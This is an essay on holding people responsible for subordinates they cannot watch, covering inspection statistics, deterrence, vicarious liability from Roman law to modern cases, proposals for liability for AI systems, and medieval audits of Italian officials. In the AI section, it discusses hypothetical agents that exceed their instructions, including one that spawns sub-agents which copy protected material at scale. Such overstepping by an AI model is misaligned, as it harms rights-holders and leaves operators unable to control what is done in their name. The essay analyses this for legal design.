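# Holding people responsible for what they cannot monitor: historical precedents and what they suggest for AI systems

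## Why people are made to answer for acts they cannot watch

Governments, armies and companies routinely make one person answer for what many others do. Ministers answer to parliament for departments of thousands, employers pay for damage their drivers cause, and military law can punish a commander who failed to supervise the troops. In this report, the *responsible person* is the one who must answer, and a *subordinate* is anyone or anything that acts under that person's authority. A subordinate may be an employee, an official, a soldier or, in some recent proposals, an AI system. In all these arrangements, the responsible person sees very little of what the subordinates do.

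Suppose a manager runs a public benefits office where 400 caseworkers each decide five claims a day, or 2,000 in total. The manager can spend half of each day checking files, which at six minutes a file covers 40 of them, or one decision in fifty. One week, a caseworker misreads a date and refuses a widow's valid claim, and another takes a £100 bribe to approve a false one. The manager had no part in either decision, didn't know about them, and could have caught them only by luck. Why hold the manager responsible for them?

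It makes at least some sense to hold the manager responsible for decisions nobody watched. The manager hires and trains the caseworkers, writes the procedures, picks which 40 files to read and decides what happens to anyone who takes a bribe, and can do all of this without watching every decision. How much sense it makes depends on how much those powers can achieve and on what people want from holding somebody responsible.

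### Answering, paying and being at fault

*Answerability* is a duty to explain what went wrong and correct it, which need not bring blame or punishment. *Liability* means having to pay or suffer a legal penalty. "Accountability" covers both in everyday use and often in political science. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, for example, Cameron and Gordon (2021) say it exists where someone acts on another's behalf and may have to answer for it under a system of rewards and sanctions. Separating answerability from liability is useful because the manager may owe the widow an explanation and a corrected decision, but no fine.

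Liability can be based on *fault*, meaning conduct that falls short of what the law expects of someone in that position. The manager then pays only if a court or regulator finds such a shortfall. Under *strict liability*, the manager pays whenever the harm occurs, however careful he or she was. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, that strict liability requires less information. A court needs only to measure the harm, whereas to find fault it must work out what a good manager would have done and whether this one did it.

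The choice between a fault rule and strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people take on. A manager who pays only when at fault can take every expected precaution, double the office's caseload, and leave claimants to bear the additional errors. If the manager pays for every error, those errors become a cost of expanding. But strict liability can penalize people however careful they are, and Polinsky and Shavell allow that people may prefer a fault rule simply because it spares those who behaved properly.

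A separate set of terms describes the responsible person's work. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) object that writers and regulators use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, and they separate the two using Cullen and Brennan's research on company boards. *Control* is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". *Monitoring* is observing what subordinates do. *Overseeing* is following others' work without doing it oneself, often at second hand, and perhaps stepping in afterwards. Control happens before or during the act, while oversight either comes after it or works through policy and governance. A manager who reads a file before the decision goes out, and can stop it, is exercising control. Reading the same file a month later is monitoring, and rewriting the training course because of what a batch of old files showed is oversight.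 Cullen and Brennan found that a board cannot do all three.

A person may also have only *nominal responsibility*, which means being named as responsible without the information or power needed to change what happens. Suppose a new rule required the manager to sign all 2,000 decisions personally. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves about 14 seconds for each, so a signature would not show that the manager had considered the decision. Manheim and Homewood describe the same problem in automated systems where a human is present "to check a box" and the design leaves no room for that human's judgement.

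### What forty checks a day can find

Let *p* be the share of decisions that contain a particular fault. One random check misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one check finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A manager who checks 40 decisions a day will probably find a common fault within a week. If one decision in 100 contains a misread date, the chance of finding one is 33% after a day and 87% after a week, or 200 checks. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 decisions, a day's checks have only a 0.4% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the manager needs about 30,000 checks (roughly 3 divided by *p*, the fault rate), which would take 750 working days, or about three years.

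In those three years the office makes 1.5 million decisions, about 150 of which contain the fault. Anyone who checks one act in fifty at random needs roughly 150 instances to occur for a 95% chance of having seen one. That number barely depends on how rare the fault is, though a rarer fault takes longer to reach it. The office can tolerate 150 misread dates because it can reopen the files. If each instance left a family homeless, 150 would be intolerable, and no manager could defend random checking as the main safeguard.

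The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every fault they see. A reviewer who misses half of them needs twice as many checks, 60,000 instead of 30,000. Manheim and Homewood note that human reviewers often fail to establish whether and when a mistake occurred, sometimes because they don't understand the system well enough.

The manager can also get by with fewer checks by targeting the claims most likely to be faulty. If a tenth of the claims, say the largest, contain half the faults, then the fault is five times as frequent among them as among claims overall, and 6,000 checks are enough. This works only while the caseworkers don't know which claims the manager targets, because a dishonest caseworker who knows will take bribes on small claims.

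### Penalties when most acts go unseen

Checks also influence people who know that they might face one. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968 and revived the economic study of law enforcement, starts from the assumption that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. For someone who is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters to them, the chance of punishment and its size count only as a product. A caseworker who takes a bribe gains *g* and loses a penalty *f* with probability *p*. The bribe pays if *g* is larger than *p* × *f*, so the penalty must be at least

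*g* ÷ *p*.

With a £100 bribe and one decision in fifty checked, that is £5,000. (If the caseworker must also hand back the £100 when caught, £4,900 will do.)

Polinsky and Shavell use a related formula that divides the harm, rather than the gain, by the chance of detection, and they trace it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. In an example from the legal reference site FindLaw, an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities detect a quarter of such acts, so the right fine is $4,000. A fine set this way leaves people free to go ahead when they gain more than others lose, which may suit a factory's emissions. With bribery, one wants to stop the act altogether, which is what dividing the gain by the chance of detection aims to do.

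Inspectors cost money, while fines mostly transfer it, so in theory the cheapest way to deter risk-neutral offenders is to check rarely and impose very large penalties. Becker derives this result, then gives reasons to doubt that it describes real offenders. He cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which usually found that offences respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, this means that offenders like risk. If caseworkers resemble them, a one-in-fifty chance of a £5,000 penalty will deter less than an even chance of a £200 penalty, although the expected penalty is £100 in both cases.

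Mistakes weaken deterrence further. Wrongful punishment weakens it as much as wrongful acquittal does, because it also shrinks the difference between the penalties that honest and dishonest people can expect. If investigators clear one in ten of the guilty caseworkers whose files they check and punish one in ten of the innocent, Polinsky and Shavell's version of the formula multiplies the expected penalty by 1 − 0.1 − 0.1, so the £5,000 penalty has to rise to £6,250. People also regard very large penalties for small wrongs as unfair, which limits how much any authority can raise them.

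The caseworker may also not have £5,000, which is when the economic argument for a responsible person is clearest. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if the penalty falls on a subordinate who cannot pay it in full, the subordinate and the employer together escape part of it, so the law should put at least the unpaid part on the employer. They add that a risk-neutral employer who expects to pay for the harm will choose contracts and monitoring that give subordinates the right incentives. The state doesn't need to know which files to check or which caseworkers to suspect, as long as it gives someone who can find out a reason to do so.

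The argument applies better to an employer with money than to a salaried manager, who may be no more able to pay than the caseworker. It also fails if the person penalized cannot change how the work is done, as with a manager in name only, because the penalty then prevents nothing.

### Orders and reports that pass through layers

The manager of 400 people rarely speaks to most of them. Instructions go down through supervisors and reports come back up, and both lose something on the way. The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this in 1967. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) builds on his definition of control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. This sense of control is narrower and more measurable than the power to start or stop an act. If each layer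 passes on a fraction *a*, then *aᵏ* remains after *k* layers. If each of five layers passes on 90%, about 59% arrives (0.9⁵). If reports on the results also lose a tenth at each layer on the way back up, the round trip preserves about 35%.

Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass on stories and drawings in a chain. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings. A drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people copied it in turn. The participants often believed they had passed on everything important. Williamson concluded that organisations also lose information this way, even when every subordinate shares the superior's aims, and that bad faith adds to the loss.

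Fewer layers would help, but each superior would then have more people to supervise. If the benefits office has 20 supervisors with 20 caseworkers each, an instruction reaches the caseworkers in two steps and 81% of it survives, again assuming that 90% survives each step. Teams of seven or eight would need three steps, and 73% would survive. Smaller teams are still better if closer supervision preserves enough more at each step to make up for the extra one.

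The 59% figure is best taken as an illustration of how quickly small losses compound, not as an estimate for any real office. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that hierarchy need not limit the size of a firm if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this depends on unrealistic assumptions, and they cite a later mathematical refutation. They conclude from a simulation that every organisation must eventually become uncontrollable, meaning that the superior lacks the information even to diagnose what is wrong. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a simulation, and their reasoning leaves out much of what organisations do about the problem. All 400 caseworkers can read the same written rule, and a manager can walk down the corridor to ask them questions, so instructions and reports don't have to pass through every layer. Some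 information is still lost, because people misread written rules too.

For the responsible person the practical consequence is that reports which come up the hierarchy cannot be the only source of information.

### Inspecting, or waiting for complaints

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, gave the two main forms of oversight names that are still in use. A *police patrol* is routine inspection that the superior initiates. A *fire alarm* is a procedure that lets other people, usually those affected by a decision, complain. Scholars had noticed that the US Congress did little patrolling of federal agencies and inferred that it had lost control of them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress was sensibly relying on fire alarms instead. Interest groups and constituents do the work of watching, and an agency that expects them to complain has a reason to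 behave well.

Whether checking every decision or investigating complaints takes less time depends mainly on how common faults are and whether anyone outside notices them. In the benefits office, a check takes six minutes, so if one decision in 10,000 is faulty, the manager spends 1,000 hours checking for every fault found. Suppose the manager relies on claimants' complaints instead, each complaint takes two hours to investigate, and one in twenty is justified. Finding each fault then takes 40 hours. If one decision in twenty is faulty, checking takes only two hours per fault. On these invented figures, the two methods take the same time per fault when one decision in 400 is faulty.

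Polinsky and Shavell make a similar distinction for the law as a whole. When victims naturally know who harmed them, as with broken contracts and most accidents, private lawsuits use that knowledge. The state has to send inspectors when victims don't know, as with much pollution.

An office that learns of its errors only through complaints will hear about wrongful refusals but almost never about wrongful approvals, and the hours it saves do not make up for this. A widow whose claim was wrongly refused will complain, but a man whose false claim was approved will not. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) gives the example of a guilty suspect, who has no reason to point out that the police should have arrested him. Staff in such an office may well learn that approving every claim keeps their manager happy.

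People who raise alarms also have interests of their own, an objection Bawn made to the fire-alarm argument in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*. Cameron and Gordon describe several ways this goes wrong. In American appeal courts, a dissenting judge on a three-judge panel can alert the Supreme Court that colleagues have departed from its doctrine. A dissenter with extreme views will do this too often, over departures the Supreme Court would prefer to let pass, and the Court may stop paying attention. In elections, challengers have a strong incentive to expose an incumbent's failures, but their alarms help voters only if voters can verify them with almost no effort. Complexity makes matters worse. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that regulation becomes biased and inconsistent when the signals reaching the politicians in charge are coarse compared with the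 decisions the agency has to make.

A third source of information is the subordinate. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, list it alongside inspection and outside complaints, but note that the person who knows most may be the least willing to tell. Polinsky and Shavell suggest encouraging confession with a slightly lower penalty. A caseworker with a one-in-fifty chance of a £5,000 penalty expects to lose £100. If the penalty is £99 for anyone who confesses before an investigation, confessing becomes slightly the better choice and deterrence hardly weakens. The office avoids the investigation and can stop the false payments early.

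Lupia and McCubbins also argue that all of this fails, and delegation amounts to abdication, when subordinates hold so much hidden knowledge that the superior cannot tell helpful acts from harmful ones. The superior may keep every formal power to reward and punish but not know which to use. This is one way responsibility can become nominal even though formal duties stay the same.

### Three purposes that can pull apart

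People want at least three things from a responsible person. Victims want compensation, lawmakers want someone with a motive to prevent further harm, and the public wants a person to question who cannot reply that the matter was someone else's job.

Questioning people about their conduct can change it. Ban and Hill (2023), in *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, assembled data on improper payments by US federal agencies to contractors and clients, which Congress has tried to reduce since the early 2000s. They found that congressional hearings on the issue reduced these payments. But agencies can count improper payments, and hearings may not have the same effect on faults that nobody measures.

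One arrangement often serves all three purposes tolerably well, but they call for different things. In the FindLaw example, the victim lost $1,000. Paying the victim that amount compensates in full but deters far too little, because three acts in four go undetected and a proper deterrent would be a $4,000 fine. The best person to pay may also not be the best person to motivate. The widow needs a payer with money, such as an insurer or the public treasury. But neither trains caseworkers, and a manager who knows that the treasury will pay has less reason to train them well.

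The threat of punishment can make it harder to get honest answers. Lupia and McCubbins observe that lying takes an opportunity and a motive, and that anyone who reports on hidden matters already has the opportunity. A heavy personal penalty supplies the motive. If the manager could lose a career over the false approvals, the public will get careful answers drafted with a lawyer, and the manager may prefer not to look into approvals at all. If an honest account carries no penalty, the public may learn what happened, but the manager has less reason to prevent false approvals.

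## Paying for a subordinate's wrongs without being at fault

Victims are most likely to be compensated when they can claim from someone with money without proving that this person was at fault. Roman law gave the customers of slave-run businesses such a claim about two thousand years ago. The main modern version is *vicarious liability*, under which one party, usually an employer, pays for wrongs that another commits in the course of the work.

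### Ships, shops and the slave's fund

From the second century BC, Roman slave-owners increasingly had slaves run their businesses. A contract bound only the people who made it, and nobody could sue a slave. Heine and Quintavalla explain in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* that owners could therefore profit from a slave's contracts without being liable for the debts, which made outsiders reluctant to deal with slaves. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, gradually introduced actions that let outsiders sue the owner. *Book IV* of Justinian's *Institutes*, a sixth-century legal textbook, sets out how much the owner owed.

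| What had happened | What the owner owed |
|---|---|
| The owner ordered the slave to make the contract | The whole debt |
| The owner put the slave in charge of a ship, shop or other business, and the slave ran up a debt in running it | The whole debt |
| The slave made a contract without the owner's consent | Any part spent for the owner's benefit, and the rest up to the value of the slave's fund |
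| The slave traded with the fund, and the owner knew | A share-out of the trading assets, in which the owner ranked equally with other creditors |
| The slave stole something or did damage | Damages, or the slave |

Roman lawyers justified the shipowner's full liability on the ground that a merchant in a distant port often had no time to find out who the captain was, whereas the owner had chosen him. If the captain borrowed money for repairs and later decided to keep it, the owner still had to repay the lender. The owner was liable even for a deputy whom the captain had appointed against the owner's orders. But he was liable only for the kind of work he had authorized. If the captain had authority to carry vegetables and agreed to carry marble, the owner was not bound.

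The slave's fund, or *peculium*, was property that the owner set aside for the slave to manage. *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), S. P. Scott's translation of Justinian's collection of earlier legal writings, shows that the owner could enlarge, reduce or withdraw it. Any debt to the owner also came out of the fund before other creditors could claim from it. For example, a slave borrows ten gold coins, pays five to one of the owner's creditors and loses the rest. The fund holds eight coins, but the slave owes the owner six, which leaves two. The owner must repay the lender those two and the five that went to the owner's creditor, so the lender loses three.

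The cap meant that an owner could let a slave trade without watching every deal. But it applied to contracts, which outsiders could refuse to make. When a slave stole or damaged something, the owner could pay the damages or hand over the slave. Justinian's compilers reasoned that a slave's misdeed should not cost the owner more than the slave was worth.

### The course of employment

English judges developed vicarious liability much later. Sir John Holt, Chief Justice in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, broadened it as commerce grew. He reasoned that if an employee did wrong while acting within the authority the employer had given, it was fairer for the employer to bear the loss than for the victim to bear it.

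The UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023) summarises the modern English law as two tests. The wrongdoer must be an employee or in a similar position, which excludes genuinely independent contractors. The wrong must also be so closely connected with what the employer authorised that a court can fairly treat it as done in the course of employment. The employer need not be at fault, but the employee must have committed a legal wrong, so an accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented usually leaves the employer with nothing to pay. (Where the employer is a company, the company pays, and its directors are not liable merely because they run it.)

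An employer who forbids an act may still have to pay for the harm it causes, because anyone who runs a business should expect employees to disobey sometimes. In an 1834 case about a cart driver who knocked someone down, the judge said that a master must pay if the servant was taking a detour while on the master's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own".

Two cases against the supermarket chain Morrisons show when an employer is liable for an employee's deliberate wrong. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held Morrisons liable for a petrol station attendant who followed a motorist to his car, ordered him never to come back and assaulted him. The attendant was abusing his position, but he was purporting to act for his employer. *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020) concerned Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor with a grudge over a disciplinary warning. Morrisons gave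 him payroll data on about 126,000 employees to pass to its external auditors. He did so but kept a copy and published the details of nearly 99,000 people, more than 9,000 of whom sued. Two lower courts held Morrisons liable, partly because an unbroken chain of events led from his task to the leak. The Supreme Court disagreed because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and his job had merely given him the opportunity.

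Skelton's motive made no difference to the harm suffered by the people whose bank details he published, so the aim of compensating them would, on its own, favour making Morrisons pay. In *BXB*, however, the Court described the core idea behind vicarious liability as making whoever benefits from an activity bear the risk of wrongs committed in the course of it. Morrisons did not benefit from Skelton's revenge, and had already spent more than £2.26 million dealing with it.

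### When the employer has a reason to supervise

Suppose a haulage firm employs a driver who owns £50,000. Each year, the driver has a 2% chance of carelessly causing an accident that would do £1,000,000 of harm. The firm can spend £6,000 a year on supervision to cut that chance to 1%. This reduces the expected annual harm from £20,000 to £10,000, so the supervision is worth its cost.

If the firm must pay for the harm, it expects to lose £20,000 a year without supervision and £16,000 with it, including the £6,000 cost of supervising. The firm therefore supervises. If only the driver is liable, the firm pays nothing after an accident and saves £6,000 by not supervising.

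In principle, the driver could demand higher wages for facing this risk, which would give the firm a reason to reduce it. But a driver who has only £50,000 cannot lose the full £1,000,000. The driver's expected loss is £1,000 a year without supervision and £500 with it, so spending £6,000 on supervision would save the firm at most £500 in wages. The driver would have to own more than £600,000 for the wage savings to exceed the cost of supervision. Without supervision, the victims bear £19,000 of the £20,000 expected harm.

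Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), treats the employee's ability to pay as one of several conditions that determine whether vicarious liability is efficient. He also argues that employers are usually better able to bear the risk, because they tend to be richer than their employees, they can average accidents over a large workforce, and one policy for a whole firm costs less to administer than many individual ones.

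A lot depends on whether the employer can observe how carefully people work. Suppose supervision is impossible, and only the driver can halve the risk, by making an extra effort that he or she would want at least £600 a year to make. The driver could lose all £50,000 after an accident, but the effort reduces that expected loss by only £500 a year. A bonus of £60,000 for every accident-free year would be enough, but the firm would pay it almost every year to save £10,000 in expected damages. Unless it could cut basic pay by nearly as much, it would do better to accept the risk. Sykes notes that even a workable bonus makes income less certain, and employees who dislike risk will want extra pay for that.

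The employer can also be too poor to pay the full damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Even under strict liability, a haulage firm worth £400,000 would not spend £6,000 on supervision that saved it only £4,000 in expected damages.

A fault rule gives such a firm a stronger reason to supervise. Under strict liability, supervision only makes the firm less likely to pay, but under a fault rule a firm that supervises properly pays nothing. The £400,000 firm expects to lose £8,000 if it fails to supervise properly, so supervision is worth the £6,000. On these figures, firms worth more than about £300,000 have reason to supervise under a fault rule, compared with about £600,000 under strict liability. The drawback is that a court must be able to tell whether the firm supervised properly, and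 victims get nothing when it did.

### Penalizing the firm that looks

A lorry crash is obvious without an internal investigation, but bribery and price-fixing often come to light only because someone looked. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman argued in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that strict liability can discourage firms from looking for such wrongs. Monitoring deters some employees, but it also uncovers wrongs that the authorities would have missed, and the firm must pay for those.

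A hypothetical firm's sales staff pay ten bribes a year, each doing £50,000 of harm, and the authorities detect one in ten. Dividing the harm by the chance of detection gives a fine of £500,000, which the firm expects to pay once a year. A monitoring programme costing £20,000 would prevent four of the bribes, but its records would lead the authorities to three of the remaining six, bringing the fines to £1.5 million. The firm is therefore better off without the programme, even though monitoring would prevent £200,000 of harm.

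Arlen and Kraakman's remedy is a lower penalty for firms that monitor, report what they find and cooperate with the authorities. In the example, monitoring raises the chance of detection to one half, so a £100,000 fine is enough to match the harm on average. Three fines and the monitoring programme together cost the firm £320,000, compared with £500,000 if it doesn't monitor. Unlike complete immunity, the lower fine still makes the firm pay for harm its monitoring fails to prevent. A discount that is too small won't work, because monitoring would cost the firm £770,000 if it still paid half the original fine.

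Since 1991, the US federal sentencing guidelines for organisations have allowed lower fines for firms that have effective compliance programmes or report their own offences. These discounts bring back some of the difficulty of a fault rule, because someone must decide whether a programme was effective. A firm may also try to earn the discount with a programme that looks thorough but finds little.

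### The Postmaster General's exception

Holt failed to extend the employer's liability to heads of government offices. In *Lane v Cotton* (1701), the owner of some Exchequer bills, a form of government debt, sued the two joint Postmasters General after the bills were stolen from a letter at the London post office. Three of the four judges found for the Postmasters. They reasoned that the Post Office was a government service and not the Postmasters' own business, that the Crown's revenue paid the staff, and that too many people handled the letters for two men to watch them all. Holt dissented, arguing that the Postmasters should answer for losses as carriers and innkeepers did, because they appointed the staff and drew salaries for taking charge of the letters.

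American courts also rejected vicarious liability for senior officials. In *Robertson v Sichel* (1888), a customs officer kept a passenger's trunk on a New York pier, where it burned. The Supreme Court held that the head of the port's customs service did not have to pay for a subordinate's negligence. It said that competent people would refuse such posts if they were liable for every wrong by a large staff doing work that no superior could do in person.

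The Court relied on that case in *Ashcroft v Iqbal* (2009). Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man detained in New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001, sued the former Attorney General, the director of the FBI and others, alleging that officials had held him in harsh conditions because of his race, religion and national origin. The Court held, by five votes to four, that officials are liable only for their own misconduct. Knowing what their subordinates were doing and acquiescing was not enough to make them liable for deliberate discrimination. Justice Souter argued in dissent that this abolished supervisors' liability in such cases.

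The exception makes sense as a rule about who pays. A senior official doesn't keep the profits of the office, often cannot choose the staff freely, and would run out of money after one serious accident. An official who faced ruin over every loss a subordinate caused might also slow the work down to protect himself. But the exception leaves the victim with a claim against a subordinate who may be unknown or unable to pay. It also gives the superior one less reason to supervise, and after *Iqbal* even some superiors who know about a wrong and do nothing do not have to pay.

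Making the government pay solves the first of these problems without bankrupting officials. The US Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 and the British Crown Proceedings Act of 1947 both allow claims against the state for many of its employees' wrongs, though the American act still excludes claims for lost letters. Courts then apply much the same test as they do to private employers. A police officer in the British Virgin Islands left his post, found his partner in a bar with another man, and opened fire with a police revolver, injuring a bystander. The Privy Council, the territory's final court of appeal, held that the government was not vicariously liable because he was acting for his own purposes, but that it had to pay for its own carelessness in giving him access to the gun. In a Jamaican case, the government was vicariously liable for a shooting by an officer who claimed to be acting on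 duty.

### A capped fund for an AI system

An AI system has no money of its own. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, calls AI entities "inherently insolvent" and concludes that the people or companies behind them should pay, which is broadly what Sykes and Shavell would predict. Some legal scholars have used Roman law to work out the details.

The best-known proposal is the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo's digital peculium, a fund attached to an AI system to cover its dealings. In Heine and Quintavalla's development of the idea, the system could make contracts up to an amount set in advance, so the people it dealt with would know how much money backed its contracts and the owner would know the most the owner could lose. They expect this to encourage useful business that owners would otherwise avoid, and suggest that insurance could cover harm to people who had no contract with the system.

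That last addition is essential, because a cap on liability for accidents recreates the problem of the driver with only £50,000. If an AI system replaced the driver at the same risks and costs, and the operator could lose no more than the fund, the fund too would have to exceed £600,000 before supervision was worthwhile. A supplier can ask how large the fund is and refuse to deal, but a pedestrian hit by the vehicle has no such choice. In a larger example from Shavell, an electricity company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, because the company cannot lose more than it owns.

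Lawmakers could require a large fund or full insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that these requirements can improve decisions about risky activities, but may keep out people with few assets who ought to take part. Insurance helps only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. An insurer that can check the operator's supervision might charge £20,000 without it and £10,000 with it, which makes it worth spending £6,000 on supervision. An insurer that can't check must charge everyone the same, so the operator has no reason to supervise.

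The Roman fund had other weaknesses. Owners could withdraw money from it and deduct what the slave owed them, although they were liable if they emptied it fraudulently. A fund for an AI system would protect outsiders only if the owner could do neither. Roman owners could also hand over the wrongdoer instead of paying. Handing over an AI system would be worth little to the victim, because the owner could keep a copy.

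Heine and Quintavalla also draw on the uncapped rule for shopkeepers and captains. Under their approach, the owner of an AI system would be fully liable for the tasks it was supposed to perform, and liability for anything else might move to the producer or programmer. Lior rejects that limit. She argues that AI agents exist only to carry out tasks that humans coded into them, so they have no frolics and their principals must answer for everything they do. Her premise looks too strong for agents that choose their own steps towards a general goal, but her conclusion doesn't depend on it. Morrisons was not liable because Skelton was serving his own interests, whereas an agent that exceeds its instructions while pursuing its operator's goal is more like the cart driver on a detour.

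Deciding which principal should pay is harder. Lior would hold liable whoever was best able to influence the system, usually its developer at first and increasingly its operator as use spreads, with joint liability where several parties had control. Legislators drafting liability bills for AI agents have to make the same choice. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent for a market report. The agent creates further agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. Mukherjee and Chang argue that current US copyright law might not hold the user liable, because vicarious liability requires the right and ability to supervise what the agents did. A Roman shipowner could not have escaped liability for the captain's deputy by showing that he lacked that right or ability.

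Mukherjee and Chang cite the peculium as a useful legal fiction, but they don't want to treat the AI system as a legal person. They propose that courts examine its goals, predictions and safety features for evidence of what the humans behind it intended, foresaw and neglected. Liability would then depend on fault again, which takes a lot of information to prove.

Strict liability would still require a definition of a wrong. A Roman owner paid damages only if the slave had done something wrongful, and a modern employer pays only if the employee has. Heine and Quintavalla suggest replacing fault with "mistakes" or "unpredictable behaviour" when the subordinate is an AI system. Neither is equivalent to fault. If a diagnostic system misses a tumour that any competent doctor would also have missed, it has made a mistake, but a hospital would not have to pay for the same mistake by a doctor.

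Heine and Quintavalla qualify the comparison with slavery because slaves were human beings who could think and feel, and the praetors could consider how a rule would affect their behaviour. A fund gives an AI system no comparable motive, so any incentive has to work on the people who build or run the system. Lawmakers can also learn little from the history about whether to begin with capped or full liability. Most historians think the full-liability actions came first, but Luuk de Ligt has argued that the capped ones did, and the surviving evidence does not settle the question.

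## Auditing officials and their staff when their term ends

A governor hired from another city can go home before anyone discovers what he owes. Classical Athens, the medieval Italian cities and the Spanish Crown guarded against this by examining officials at the end of their terms. These officials worked with fairly little supervision while in office, but afterwards they had to stay for days or weeks so that anyone with a grievance could come forward. This is fire-alarm oversight in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, except that people complain after the official has lost the power to retaliate. It takes much less work than continuous inspection, but someone wronged in the first month of a term may have to wait until the term ends for a remedy.

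The Athenians called their examination the *euthyna*. Most officials served for a year. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a fourth-century BC work attributed to Aristotle, ten auditors picked by lot then went through the official's accounts and brought him before a jury. If the jury found theft or bribery, he paid ten times the sum involved, but for lesser maladministration he usually paid only the sum itself. For a few days, other examiners sat in the marketplace, where any citizen could hand in a written complaint naming the official, the offence and a suitable penalty. According to the orator Aeschines, an official who had not yet passed the examination could not leave the country, make a will or dedicate his property to a god, because that property was the city's security. A tenfold penalty is enough to deter a risk-neutral thief if auditors catch at least one theft in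 ten.

### The podestà and his household

From the late twelfth century, many Italian cities entrusted their government to a *podestà*, a salaried outsider who was supposed to stay out of the leading families' feuds. Bologna's podestà brought his own judges, notaries and officers with him (Loss 2023, *Studying Corruption and Anticorruption in a Late Medieval Commune*). In 1195, the podestà Guido da Pistoia and his household were accused of spending the city's money on themselves and taking bribes to influence verdicts. A crowd then chased him through the streets and tore out his teeth. The earliest evidence of a formal audit in Bologna comes from the same year.

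The audit, or *sindacato*, was a court where people could bring such grievances. Storti (2021), in *1385*, explains that the podestà answered there for himself and for his large household, which handled policing, justice and taxes. Members of the household also underwent the audit themselves. A citizen robbed by a guard could therefore complain about the guard, or about the podestà who had failed to punish him.

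Whether an official had to be at fault to be held liable depended on the city and the date. Bologna's statutes of 1250–67 punished officials for what they did knowingly and excused honest mistakes. The 1335 version dropped that excuse and listed error alongside fraud and malice, which brought officials closer to strict liability.

By the fourteenth century the audit was familiar enough to appear in comic fiction. Fornasiero (2022), in *Il sindacato del podestà nel Trecento*, cites a story from Boccaccio's *Decameron* in which two pranksters stage a fake quarrel before an incompetent judge in Florence while a third pulls down the judge's breeches. One of the two then swears to raise the matter at the judge's audit. Auditors evidently had to expect some false complaints.

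### Giuliano Spinola at Reggio, 1374

Cities seldom kept audit records for long after a case closed, so historians know the procedure mainly from statutes. Reggio Emilia kept the register of one audit, and Fornasiero has reconstructed the audit stage by stage. The podestà was Giuliano Spinola, a Genoese nobleman whose father had been a counsellor to Bernabò Visconti, the lord of Milan. Visconti took over Reggio in 1371 and appointed Spinola the next year, initially for twelve months, but Spinola stayed for 28 months.

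The audit began on 26 August 1374. Regina della Scala, Visconti's wife and co-ruler, had dismissed Spinola and sent a Milanese jurist, Antonio della Ecclesia, to examine him and his household. Under the city's statutes, the incoming podestà should have drawn three auditors by lot from the city council: a judge, a knight and a merchant, each over thirty. Della Ecclesia instead told Spinola's deputy to make the draw. Three citizens of Reggio joined della Ecclesia on the panel, and Milan and Reggio each supplied a notary.

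Two days later, before the crier had invited any complaints, the auditors set out 22 general charges, mostly about managing public affairs and property and keeping the peace. Very similar lists survive from audits at Reggio in 1382 and 1384, so the auditors were probably working from a template, which would have let them begin without knowing what had gone wrong.

Spinola and his staff appeared on 29 August, swore an oath and denied everything. They also produced thirteen guarantors, who pledged their own goods and land to cover any fine that the accused could not pay.

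Giovannino de Montebello, a member of the household, presented the defence the next day. He disputed the charges, asked the auditors to redraft them and objected that the timetable was too short. The auditors promised to publish the documents and let him attend when witnesses testified, but they defended their procedure and gave him five days to prepare.

On 31 August the auditors sent out the town crier, Simone de Marano. He announced that anyone, of whatever rank, could bring a complaint to the palace from the next day until the following Sunday. The auditors received 111 complaints. A notary wrote each one down, often translating it into Latin, so a complainant didn't need to know the language of the court.

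Most of the complaints came from people who had supplied labour or goods without getting paid, often under threat or after violence. Others accused the household of theft, assault and unjustified torture, or of letting people brawl and carry weapons. Giovanni de Putis, who represented the city, accused Spinola of failing to keep his household in order and of leaving officials in post for too long. He also alleged that Spinola had kept the proceeds of some fines and neglected to record or collect others. Finally, he wanted the city's bell back, because Spinola had moved it from its usual chapel and the city needed it to summon its magistrates.

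One of Spinola's guards, Bonino of Parma, was the only member of the household who failed to appear when summoned. Pietro Latomba had lodged a complaint against him on 4 September. A messenger took the summons to Bonino's house in front of two witnesses, but he stayed away, so the auditors fined him 1,000 pounds for disobedience and gave him eight more days to appear. A second man then accused him of extortion, theft and violence. Bonino ignored that summons too. Courts of the time treated absence as an admission of guilt, and the auditors fined him another 1,000 pounds and sentenced him to hang.

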